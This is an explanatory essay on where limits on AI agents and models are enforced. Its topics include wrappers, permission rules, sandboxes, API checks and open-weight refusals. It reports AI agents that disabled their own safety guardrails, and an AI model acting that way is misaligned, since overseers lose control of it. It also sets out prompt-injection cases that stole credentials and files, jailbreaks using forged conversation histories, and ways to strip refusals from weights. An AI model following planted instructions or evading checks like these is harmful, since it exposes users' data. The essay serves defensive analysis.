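Mastercard has tried to include the customer's intention in the check. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* reports a November 2026 booking in which an agent built by Booked AI found, booked and paid for a flight. The customer first approved the flight and its fare, and Mastercard linked that approval to the payment. If the details had not matched, the payment would not have gone ahead. In the Lisbon example, an agent that switched to a fare of 290 would stay under the traveller's cap of 300 but fail this check, because the traveller approved 240. The report covers one successful purchase, so it describes how the design would refuse a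 mismatched payment but does not show a refusal. Nobody had publicly tried to defeat the design.

The owners of these outside checks can loosen them too. Pinsent Masons considers strong customer authentication a poor fit for agents that make many payments for a customer, because it was designed for human buyers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in March 2026 that it would consider whether the rules need to change for such payments (Payment Expert, 2026). OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. Nobody would then ask the traveller at the moment of payment. A limit of 300 would still hold against the agent in all three versions if the bank or the card network checked it. If only the wrapper checked it, an agent that got around the wrapper could exceed the limit.

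## How far do limits in the product around the model hold?

In early 2023 most people used OpenAI's models through ChatGPT, a website where a person typed a message, read the answer and decided what to do next. At the end of March, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published Auto-GPT, a free program that called OpenAI's GPT-4 model through the API. The user typed in a goal, and the program worked towards it by searching the web, writing files and running code. BabyAGI, a smaller program by the investor Yohei Nakajima, appeared at about the same time. Both projects put a loop, a memory and some tools around the model without changing the model itself.

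### How a loop turns answers into actions

In outline, such a program does the following:

```
history = goal + list_of_tools
repeat:
    reply  = call_model(history)
    action = read_action(reply)
    if action == "finish": stop
    if not user_approves(action): stop
    result = run(action)
    history = history + reply + result
```

Suppose the goal is to find the cheapest of three hotels and save its price in a file. The model's first reply contains a request for a web search on the first hotel. The program runs the search and adds the result to the history, so the second call to the model includes that price. The second and third replies contain requests to search for the other two hotels, the fourth contains a request to write the file, and the fifth is a message that the task is finished. Each reply is ordinary text, much like one in a chat window, but in a chat a person would have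 done the searching, copied the results back and saved the file.

The program resends the history with every call. A long history doesn't fit into one request, so Auto-GPT saved notes and looked up the relevant ones later.

Removing the person also removes the chance to catch errors between steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a harmful mistake, independently of the others, a task of 100 steps has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Auto-GPT therefore waited by default for the user's approval before each action. The user could also approve several steps at once, or run the program without approval in a "continuous mode", which its documentation advised against. The approval step was one line in a program on the user's own computer, so the user could have deleted it even if there had been no continuous mode.

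### Why the chat product's limits did not apply

ChatGPT gave one answer per message, allowed subscribers only a few dozen GPT-4 messages every few hours, and offered most users no tools. These limits applied only to the website. Auto-GPT used the API, a separate product for developers building their own programs, so it could send each request as soon as the previous reply arrived, for as long as the user paid. The model's trained refusals, the account checks and the API's own rate limits still applied because they ran on OpenAI's servers.

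OpenAI wasn't trying to hold developers to the website's limits, so Auto-GPT didn't break any safeguard. But a provider that wanted all requests to pass through its own wrapper would have trouble checking that they did. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* discusses Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs on the user's computer. A request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other API client, so the servers can't detect whether the program that sent it has an approval dialog.

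### Permission rules and their off-switches

Today's coding agents use the same loop with better models and more elaborate controls. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) compares three that run on the programmer's own computer: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. In all three, the model generates the tool calls, so the wrapper has to stop any dangerous ones.

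Claude Code sorts tool calls with three kinds of rule: allow, ask and deny. Anthropic explains that the wrapper checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and acts on the first match. Suppose a programmer uses git, a tool that tracks changes to code, and allows every git command except `git push`, which sends the changes to a shared server and which the programmer denies. When the model issues a command to view the history, only the allow rule matches, and the command runs. When the model issues `git push`, the deny rule matches first and the wrapper blocks the command. A narrower allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. If the programmer denies a whole tool, the wrapper removes it from the list the model receives.

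These rules compare text, so the same push written slightly differently doesn't match. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names.

When no rule covers an action, the permission mode sets how often the wrapper asks the user. In manual mode, it asks before most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode skips nearly all prompts. The first time a user chooses it, Claude Code shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility, then records the acceptance in a settings file on the same computer so that later sessions skip the warning. Deny rules still apply in this mode, and Claude Code still asks before the agent deletes something like the user's whole home folder, though another documented setting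 turns off that prompt too.

Codex has separate settings for what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI documents a sandbox mode that removes the file and network boundaries and an approval policy that never asks, and an owner can choose both.

Plaskett saw little to add about these options, because the vendors document the risk themselves and the options work as intended. They also have legitimate uses, such as letting an agent work overnight, when nobody is awake to answer questions, in an isolated environment (a container) that holds nothing of value. Leaving them out wouldn't stop the owner from getting around the limits, especially in Codex, whose source code is public.

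### How much a reviewer catches

Anthropic's usage data showed that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't show that users approved carelessly, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Experienced users auto-approved about twice as often as new ones but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting is an effective safeguard only if users are watching and can tell that the agent has gone wrong.

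The classifier in auto mode doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and lets through about 17 per cent of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user asked. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and ten of them are overeager. The classifier would stop about eight of the ten and let about two through, and it would also block about four harmless actions. That may be better than a bored person would do, though Anthropic gives no comparable figure for people.

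In many sessions the classifier's verdict now comes from Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code blocks an action if no verdict arrives. But Claude Code still runs on the laptop, and the laptop's owner can pick a mode that needs no verdict.

### Sandboxes and what gets past them

A sandbox covers the scripts that text rules miss. It also reduces permission prompts, since a command that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need approval. Anthropic counted 84 per cent fewer prompts in its own use of sandboxing, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

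Default settings differ between products. According to OpenAI's *Codex*, the agent has no network access by default, and on the user's own computer the sandbox typically confines it to the current project folder. Plaskett found in May 2026 that Cursor's desktop program also used a sandbox by default on Macs. Claude Code's terminal version had its sandbox off by default and couldn't use one on Windows without a Linux layer.

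All three agents can also run a command outside the sandbox if the user approves. By default, the agent in Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and a broad allow rule can let the retry run without asking the user. Anthropic offers a strict mode that removes the retry.

Anthropic chose a firmer boundary for Cowork, whose users often can't judge a command by reading it. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no part of the product could grant an exception. Running everything there made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and continued to run code inside.

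A boundary around the model can prevent harm when the model's judgement fails. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's own staff by emailing an employee a ready-made prompt and asking them to run it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences look for instructions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. A sandbox that blocked the address or kept the credentials out of reach would have stopped the theft even when the model complied.

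In the second incident, the boundary worked as designed but the data still got out. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in a Cowork folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic's address, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic then added a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards only requests carrying the token issued to that machine. Anthropic concluded that approving an address permits everything an agent can do there.

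Like the approval dialog, a sandbox on a laptop protects against a mistaken deletion or a planted instruction, but not against the programmer, who can start the agent without it.

### When the employer controls the settings

A company can restrict its programmers through Claude Code's managed settings, which override the programmers' own settings with a few exceptions. The company can use them to disable the mode that skips permission prompts, or to make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the company's. Anthropic offers several ways to deliver these settings, and the delivery method determines whom they bind.

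The company can store the policy in a part of the operating system that only an administrator can change. If the programmer doesn't have administrator rights, the company controls this rule even though the programmer has the laptop. Windows also has a registry, or settings database, for each user, which the user can edit without special rights. Claude Code gives a policy stored there the lowest priority and ignores it if an administrator has supplied one elsewhere.

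The company can also enter the policy in Anthropic's web console, from which Claude Code downloads it at start-up and every hour. This is weaker, even though the policy is stored on a server, because a program on the laptop still has to fetch and apply it. Anthropic says that on a first start the session may open before the policy arrives. If the download fails, Claude Code normally uses its last saved copy, or runs without the downloaded policy if it has none, though a company can set it to refuse to start instead. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* described these settings as "a client-side control" and warned that people with administrator rights on an unmanaged device could modify the program, its files or the network configuration.

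Many programmers have administrator rights because they often install software. A company that leaves them those rights has set a strong default, which will stop people from switching off the prompts on a whim but won't stop someone determined to do so.

Managed settings also apply only to the product that reads them. A programmer could use a different agent, or write a short loop like the one above and call a model with a personal key. To prevent that, the company has to control which programs run on the laptop and what the laptop can connect to. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in one of two sandboxed modes. It also describes a managed network policy that blocks unwanted destinations and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar one.

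### Wrappers on the provider's servers

In a hosted product, the user's computer shows a web page and the rest runs elsewhere. When Claude writes and runs code on the claude.ai website, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's infrastructure, with a file system that lasts only for that session. OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in containers it manages. Altering the web page changes what the user's browser shows and sends, but not the agent loop, the tools or the sandbox.

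Claude Code runs both on programmers' laptops and on the web, and the two versions apply settings differently. A settings file can start a laptop session in the mode that skips prompts, but cloud sessions ignore that setting. Cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's servers, also don't read the managed settings stored on a company laptop, so the company has to set a policy in the web console as well.

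The web version also handles credentials differently. An agent that pushes code from a laptop usually uses whatever access the programmer has. In the web version, the sandbox holds only a limited credential that works with a proxy outside it. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks the credential and the content of the push, for example that it goes only to the branch (the line of development) configured for the session. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real access token and sends the request to GitHub, the website that stores the code. Even if a planted instruction took over everything inside the sandbox, the agent couldn't push to another branch through this route, and there would be no GitHub token in the sandbox to steal.

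The claude.ai container can do little damage, but it has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's files, which is why programmers still run agents on their laptops. The provider can also remove a hosted limit, as OpenAI did when it let ChatGPT's cloud browser sign in to websites. Users who dislike a limit can switch to a product without it.

### Why a system prompt enforces nothing

Suppose a company writes "Never push to the main branch" in the system prompt, or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code gives to the model. The wrapper combines this instruction with the user's request, the files the agent has read and the results of its tools, and the model generates its next words from all of that text. As with the spending limit of 300, no program checks the agent's actions against the instruction.

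The model will usually comply, but it may not during a long task, when a request is ambiguous, or after it reads a planted instruction. Anthropic says that instructions of this kind shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. A user can add a deny rule to block pushes, but the rule may miss a command written in an unusual way. The proxy in the web version examines the push itself, so the wording of the command makes no difference.

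Better training narrows the gap but does not close it. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of planted instructions from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and about 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. These figures measure resistance to attack, not obedience to a system prompt, but both depend on the model weighing one piece of text against another. A sentence in the prompt does not intercept any attempts, so it cannot act as a reference monitor, which has to intercept all of them.

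A system prompt is still the easiest way to tell an agent what the user wants. An agent told not to push to the main branch will rarely trigger the rule that blocks it.

### Controls within the agent's reach

An agent with its user's full rights can alter any control that the user can alter. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two such cases among its own agents in October 2026. This can happen without an attacker or a hostile model, since an agent may change a settings file just to help it finish a task. The remedy is to keep the control where the agent has no right to change it, just as a company that wants a policy to bind its programmers has to keep it where they can't change it.

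Claude Code follows this rule in part. It protects certain files and folders, including its own settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and the user's ordinary allow rules can't approve changes to them in advance. But the wrapper does the checking, and it allows these changes in the mode that skips prompts. A settings file that belongs to an administrator is safer, as long as the agent doesn't run with administrator rights.

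Outsiders can also affect a control if the wrapper loads its configuration from files they supply. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file containing a command into a shared code project. When a programmer downloaded the project and opened it in Claude Code, the command ran before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads such files.

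Cowork keeps more of its controls outside the virtual machine in which the agent runs. The user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store, and the virtual machine gets a single-session token that can be revoked without affecting the user's access. Two of the six main mechanisms that isolate the virtual machine work from outside it and would hold even if the agent gained full control of the system inside. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

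Cowork's virtual machine also makes the agent harder to monitor, because the security software that companies install on staff laptops to detect suspicious activity can't inspect activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve a log of events afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

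## What can a provider enforce through its API?

Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's servers, whichever wrapper sent it. The provider can read the request, refuse it, count it against an account and cut off the reply. It can therefore enforce on its own servers, for every customer, any limit that depends only on requests and replies. But an agent acts outside those servers, and the provider relies on the customer's program to report what the agent did.

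### One payment, message by message

In the travel company example, the company's own program uses OpenAI's API to book a flight to Lisbon for 240. The program first sends OpenAI the company's account key, the system prompt, the traveller's request and a list of tools, including one called `pay`. OpenAI's servers can verify the key, check the quota and scan the text, but OpenAI has to trust that a traveller wrote the request and that `pay` does what its description says.

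The model replies with a request to run `pay` for 240, labelled with a call number. The provider's servers produce this message, so the provider can withhold it. The message may have the status "completed", but according to OpenAI this means only that the model has finished generating the call. The developer's application still has to execute it.

The program then asks the traveller for approval and contacts the card network. None of that traffic reaches OpenAI.

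Finally, the program sends back the call number with a line of text such as "paid, reference LX52". The servers can check that the number belongs to a call the model made, but not whether the program made the payment, the traveller approved it or the line is true. The model then writes that the flight is booked. It would write the same thing if the bank had declined the card but a bug had made the program report success.

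Even if OpenAI could detect false tool results, it couldn't assume they were misuse. Developers routinely test agents with invented results so that they don't, for example, buy a real ticket every time they change the code.

### Warnings that the developer acknowledges

OpenAI has tried to make developers respond to the safety checks that its servers attach to some proposed actions, such as mouse clicks. According to OpenAI's API reference, *Create a model response*, each check has an identifier and may include a type and a message. The developer's program acknowledges a check by returning its identifier. In a 2025 forum thread, *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer quoted the error that OpenAI's server returned when the acknowledgement was missing.

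The server can therefore require an acknowledgement, but it can't detect whether anybody read the warning. The developer in the thread wanted to know how to make the error go away. Steel, which provides browsers for agents, publishes starter code in *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* that acknowledges every check automatically, though it advises developers to turn this off in production and ask a person each time. OpenAI could look for acknowledgements that arrive faster than a person could read the warning, but a program can add a delay.

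The acknowledgement also arrives late, because the program sends it with a screenshot taken after the action. If the acknowledgement is missing, OpenAI can refuse to continue the conversation but can't undo a click that has already happened.

### A history that the caller supplies

The caller usually resends the conversation with every request, so the history may describe a conversation that never took place. According to OpenAI's manual, messages in the model's name are "presumed to have been generated by the model". Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, published in March 2025, reported that a false history could get most of the leading models it tested to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. It suggested that providers either sign the history or keep it on their own servers.

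Web developers have long had the same problem with cookies. A web server normally forgets a visitor between requests, so it gives the browser a short note, the cookie, which the browser returns with the next request. If the cookie contains "lamp, 100", the visitor can change it to "lamp, 1". A shop can prevent this by computing a code from the note and a secret key that never leaves the server:

```
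cookie = "lamp, 100"
code   = sign(cookie, SECRET_KEY)
```

The browser stores both. When it sends them back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the cookie if the result differs. The visitor can read the price but can't change it without the key.

The code has to cover everything that matters. If it covered only the price, a buyer could attach a cheap lamp's signed price to an expensive one, much as attackers did with the shopping-cart plugin described earlier. A signature also doesn't show that a note is the latest version. If a cookie records a gift-card balance of 50, a visitor can save a copy, spend the money and put the copy back. To prevent this, the shop has to keep a record on its own server.

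### Signed reasoning

Anthropic signs part of the conversation history. Its models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning encrypted in a "thinking block", which the caller sends back with the next request. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that people had been editing earlier parts of conversations to get at the reasoning and train other models on it. The API now checks that nothing before a thinking block has changed. On several models the check applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026, and on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone.

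According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, the check covers the system prompt, the set of tools and every earlier message. Each block also records the one before it, so a caller can't remove a block from the middle. If something has changed, the API rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, drops the affected blocks and answers without them. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so someone Anthropic has banned can't easily continue the same conversations from a new account.

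These checks protect the reasoning more than the history. Many programs edit their history for ordinary reasons, such as summarising a long session to save space, and Anthropic lets them send the edited version without the old thinking blocks. A signature also doesn't show that a tool result is true. If the travel company's program wrongly reported "paid", the check shows only that the report hasn't changed since.

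### Histories on the server, and words in the model's name

The other remedy is for the provider to store the conversation. With OpenAI's API, the developer can send just the new messages and the identifier of the previous response. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes a similar option called a thread. Developers choose whether to use these options, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot always keep the conversation on the server, so Microsoft considered them immune to false histories.

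OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of agents in situations such as deleting data or transferring sensitive files. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer uses one of three mechanisms for preserving context between calls, which let OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. Otherwise, OpenAI can alert the developer but doesn't stop the agent. The system doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API. Because it runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may already be complete before the system stops the agent.

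Providers can also stop accepting some of the text written in the model's name. Anthropic's API used to let callers write the beginning of a reply for the model to continue, which developers used, for example, to force a particular format. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models reject such requests. Anthropic makes an exception when one model breaks off its reply with a refusal and the developer passes the partial reply to another model. The server issues a token with the refusal, and the developer must use it within five minutes, from the same organisation and with the same request. The ban applies only to the final message, so callers still supply the model's earlier messages.

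### Tools that the provider runs

When a provider runs a tool itself, it doesn't have to trust the caller about what happened. If the model asks for OpenAI's web search, OpenAI's servers run the search, so OpenAI knows what it returned. The developer can limit the search to certain websites, or to stored copies of pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI's code tool runs in a container, and the developer can cut off its network access or allow only named addresses.

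OpenAI's servers enforce these settings, so a planted instruction can't change them. The developer chooses them, though, so they limit only the model and outsiders. The developer can always choose looser settings or run a different tool at home.

A provider can only partly enforce approval for some tools. Through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services, OpenAI's servers can call another company's service directly. If the developer requires approval for each call, the servers wait until it arrives. This is a better enforcement point than the safety check on a click, because the server itself makes the call. But the approval still comes from the developer's program, according to OpenAI's integration guide, and the developer can set the tool never to require one.

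### Classifiers and their errors

Classifiers on the provider's servers scan requests, and customers can't switch them off. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the process the company introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, which sorts requests by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue for some time, usually seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. It can also withhold a reply to a suspicious user until the reply passes a further check, so that no part of a harmful answer appears.

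Classifiers miss some attacks and refuse some harmless requests. In early 2025 Anthropic published figures for prototype classifiers designed to stop people from extracting dangerous knowledge, such as how to make chemical weapons. In a test with 10,000 automatically written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary users' requests, or 3,800 per million, and increased the computation required by about 24 per cent.

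If every attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a provider also has to count the blocked requests from each account. By the twentieth attempt, the server may have blocked 19 requests from the same account, which the provider can then suspend.

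False alarms can stop people who are defending themselves. In 2026, while Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

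### Verified customers and suspended accounts

A provider can reduce such false alarms by finding out who the customer is. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a programme that gives reviewed customers access to models for security work. It has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and Red needs separate approval. OpenAI's servers check which models an account may use, so a customer without approval cannot gain access by naming a restricted model in a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI classifies as a critical cybersecurity risk, customers must also register the internet addresses their requests will come from. A thief who stole only the account key could not use it from elsewhere.

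An access tier determines who can use the model, but it doesn't control what they do with the output. OpenAI states that the programme doesn't configure the customer's tools or set the scope of the work. It tells developers to review each proposed tool call themselves and to block actions when that review isn't available.

If OpenAI detects suspicious activity, it can suspend access, but it may not know which of a developer's users was responsible. It therefore asks developers to attach a user identifier to each request. In its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user if the developer supplies identifiers, and the whole organisation if not. This gives developers a reason to supply them, but OpenAI also relies on developers to do so accurately. A blocked user can get a new identifier by opening a second account with the developer, which OpenAI asks developers to prevent.

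Despite these gaps, suspending accounts gives the provider some control after a failure. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could find these accounts because it runs the model.

### Work spread over many accounts

A suspension applies to an account, and one person can have many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary use. A per-account cap low enough to stop such a campaign would also stop many honest customers, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong together.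 Anthropic managed this in the cases it reported, but nobody can tell how many campaigns it missed.

Spreading requests over several providers makes this even harder. A September 2026 warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, describes how the companies it names send requests through cloud platforms, resellers that hide information about the user, and a grey market of proxies. If one route stops working, their software switches to another.

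People can also divide a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. If one account asks for the first part and another for the second, a classifier that judges each conversation separately won't flag either. The provider can compare accounts, but it can't see the parts people send to a competitor or to a model they run at home.

### Models trained on the answers

The campaigns that Anthropic described were collecting training data for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with answers from the API, without having the original model's weights.

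The provider has to show its customers the model's answers, just as a broadcaster has to show its subscribers the film, and in both cases the audience may be recording. A camera pointed at the screen copies a whole film in two hours, but each answer reveals only a little about the model. An imitator therefore needs millions of answers and its own computers to train a copy, which may still fall short of the original.

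According to Anthropic, the original model's safeguards are unlikely to carry over to an imitation. The original's classifiers and account checks stay on its provider's servers, and the imitator decides whether to train the new model to refuse harmful requests. If the imitator publishes the weights, anyone can run the imitation without a provider monitoring its use.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less effective, because an imitator learns less from a final answer than from the steps that led to it. But imitators can also buy logs of other people's conversations, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In those cases, the provider's servers answered legitimate questions from legitimate customers, and the misuse happened afterwards.

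The accusations come from the American government and from companies that lose business to imitators, and China has publicly rejected them. It is therefore uncertain how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, though there is no dispute that a model can learn from another model's answers.

### Stolen weights

Everything the provider enforces on its servers depends on the weights staying there. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without any of those controls, just as if the developer had published the weights.

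In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not withdraw the ones people had already downloaded. The researchers' machines were clients because Meta's conditions of use were meant to restrain the people who controlled those machines. A provider that keeps the weights on its own machines removes the risk that a recipient will leak them, but intruders or dishonest employees still could.

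Model weights are slow to steal because they take up so much space. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights. A thief who can send a gigabyte a second out of the data centre needs about 17 minutes to copy them. If the provider limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a megabyte a second, the copy takes more than 11 days, which gives the provider time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, but they do nothing against distillation, which needs only the answers.

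### Recognising the official program

A provider may also want its servers to accept requests only from its own program, for example so that every user sees its approval dialogs. It may have a commercial reason too, since some subscriptions include heavy use of the provider's own agent at a flat price. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked other coding agents, including OpenCode, that had been using customers' Claude subscriptions by imitating Claude Code's requests.

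The server can judge only by the request, and anyone with the official program can watch what it sends and write another program that sends the same thing. A secret key inside the program would be no safer than the key in the atlas. Checks that a request came from the official program are therefore client-side, even though a server carries them out.

The provider can still make its client laborious to imitate by changing how the server tests for it. In 1999 Microsoft released a chat program that could connect to AOL's messaging network, and AOL repeatedly altered its servers to shut it out. Microsoft matched each change until AOL began exploiting a flaw in its own chat program to make it run code sent by the server and return the result. Microsoft's program didn't have the flaw, so it couldn't return the correct result. Microsoft could have tried to calculate each result some other way, but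 AOL could change the code at any time, and Microsoft gave up.

On devices that support it, attestation gives the provider stronger evidence that the user has the genuine program and approval dialog. It doesn't show whether anybody reads the dialog before clicking "yes".

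## Do limits trained into downloadable weights last?

The limits a provider enforces on its servers don't apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. That person has the weights, any filter that came with them and the code that runs both, and can run it all offline. The atlas publisher could make its program ask a server for the date, but the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on a check like that. Anything the developer wants to enforce has to be in the files before anyone downloads them, which makes these the most plainly client-side limits on any AI system.

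### Filters shipped beside a model

An early example is Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into an image. Stability AI released its weights in August 2022, along with code that included a safety filter. The filter was a separate program that compared each finished image with a list of mostly sexual concepts and showed a black rectangle instead if the match was too close. The model still generated the forbidden image, so users could see it by running the model without the filter. Popular programs for using Stable Diffusion soon left the filter out or let people switch it off.

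Developers still release filters alongside open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls disabling them trivial but says they prevent accidents, stop people who won't or can't change the code, and give companies a ready-made part for their own products. For example, a company that builds a homework helper on an open-weight model may run a filter on its own server, where pupils can't remove it.

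### Refusals trained into the weights

A trained refusal is harder to remove than a filter because it has no separate code to delete. But people who download the model don't have to find the refusal among its weights by hand, because the methods developers use to adjust all the weights at once work just as well for them.

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its report carried by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which produced dangerous instructions and code for stealing credit card details.

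The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and the download count doesn't show how many people use altered models, or for what, because one person may download many models or never run them.

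WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, gives an independent count of over 6,000 models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face that people had altered with one recent technique, up from about 600 in 2024. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the number of models without safeguards on the site at about 7,000. He had searched for two common labels, one of which also covers other techniques, so the two figures don't imply a decline.

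People can download an altered model even if they couldn't have altered it themselves. Weights therefore share the "break once, break everywhere" weakness of DVDs, and they are weaker in one respect, because a method that works on one model often works on the next with little change. The original developers also can't tell how people use the copies, which run on private computers. Some uses are legitimate. For example, security researchers want a model that will discuss attacks, and police may want one to simulate a terrorist plot.

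Google told the Financial Times that removing safeguards was a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its models before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses its models' capabilities before release and withholds those that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both accounts focus on the decision to release, and neither company claimed that its models' refusals would last afterward.

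### Why a behaviour is easier to undo than a gap in knowledge

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in hundreds of billions of tokens of text or more, and in doing so picks up knowledge of subjects such as French and chemistry. In post-training, far fewer examples teach it how to respond, including which requests to refuse. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison has often learned about the poison in pretraining, and post-training leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that further training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and instead adds a thin layer over them that more training can remove.

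In the atlas example, a refusal corresponds to the licence check, and a gap in knowledge corresponds to a map that the publisher left off the disc, which a user can't get by removing the check.

The two also differ in how much the owner has to change. Refusal is a general tendency across many subjects, so a change that makes the model more compliant can affect all of them at once. Missing facts have to be restored separately, because training a model on the temperature a reaction needs doesn't teach it how long the reaction takes. The owner has to find a text that contains each missing fact and train the model on it.

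### How well trained defences resist tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights after release, by further training or direct editing. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that its refusals survive tampering. These defences are hard to judge because their designers usually choose the attacks used to test them. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), designers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attack such defences, the best withstand several hundred steps. Casper gives a lower estimate of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

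In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a common test of how well models resist tampering. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Two of the nine used only harmless data, to imitate a developer adapting a model for ordinary work. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging result.

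A second model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the tampered model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, so a model that had answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly still had to answer at least 40.5 per cent. Without this rule the results would have been misleading. One model became highly compliant under the harshest training, but its general score fell from 59 to 18 per cent, so its harmful answers would probably have been of little use.

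Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. The best of the five defended versions lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but its general score was about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

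Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. Four changed the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities without preventing much. After the researchers tuned it, one defence cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but it failed against the full-strength attack. So such a defence might hold against someone who makes a half-hearted attempt or whose training data happens to contain a few harmful examples.

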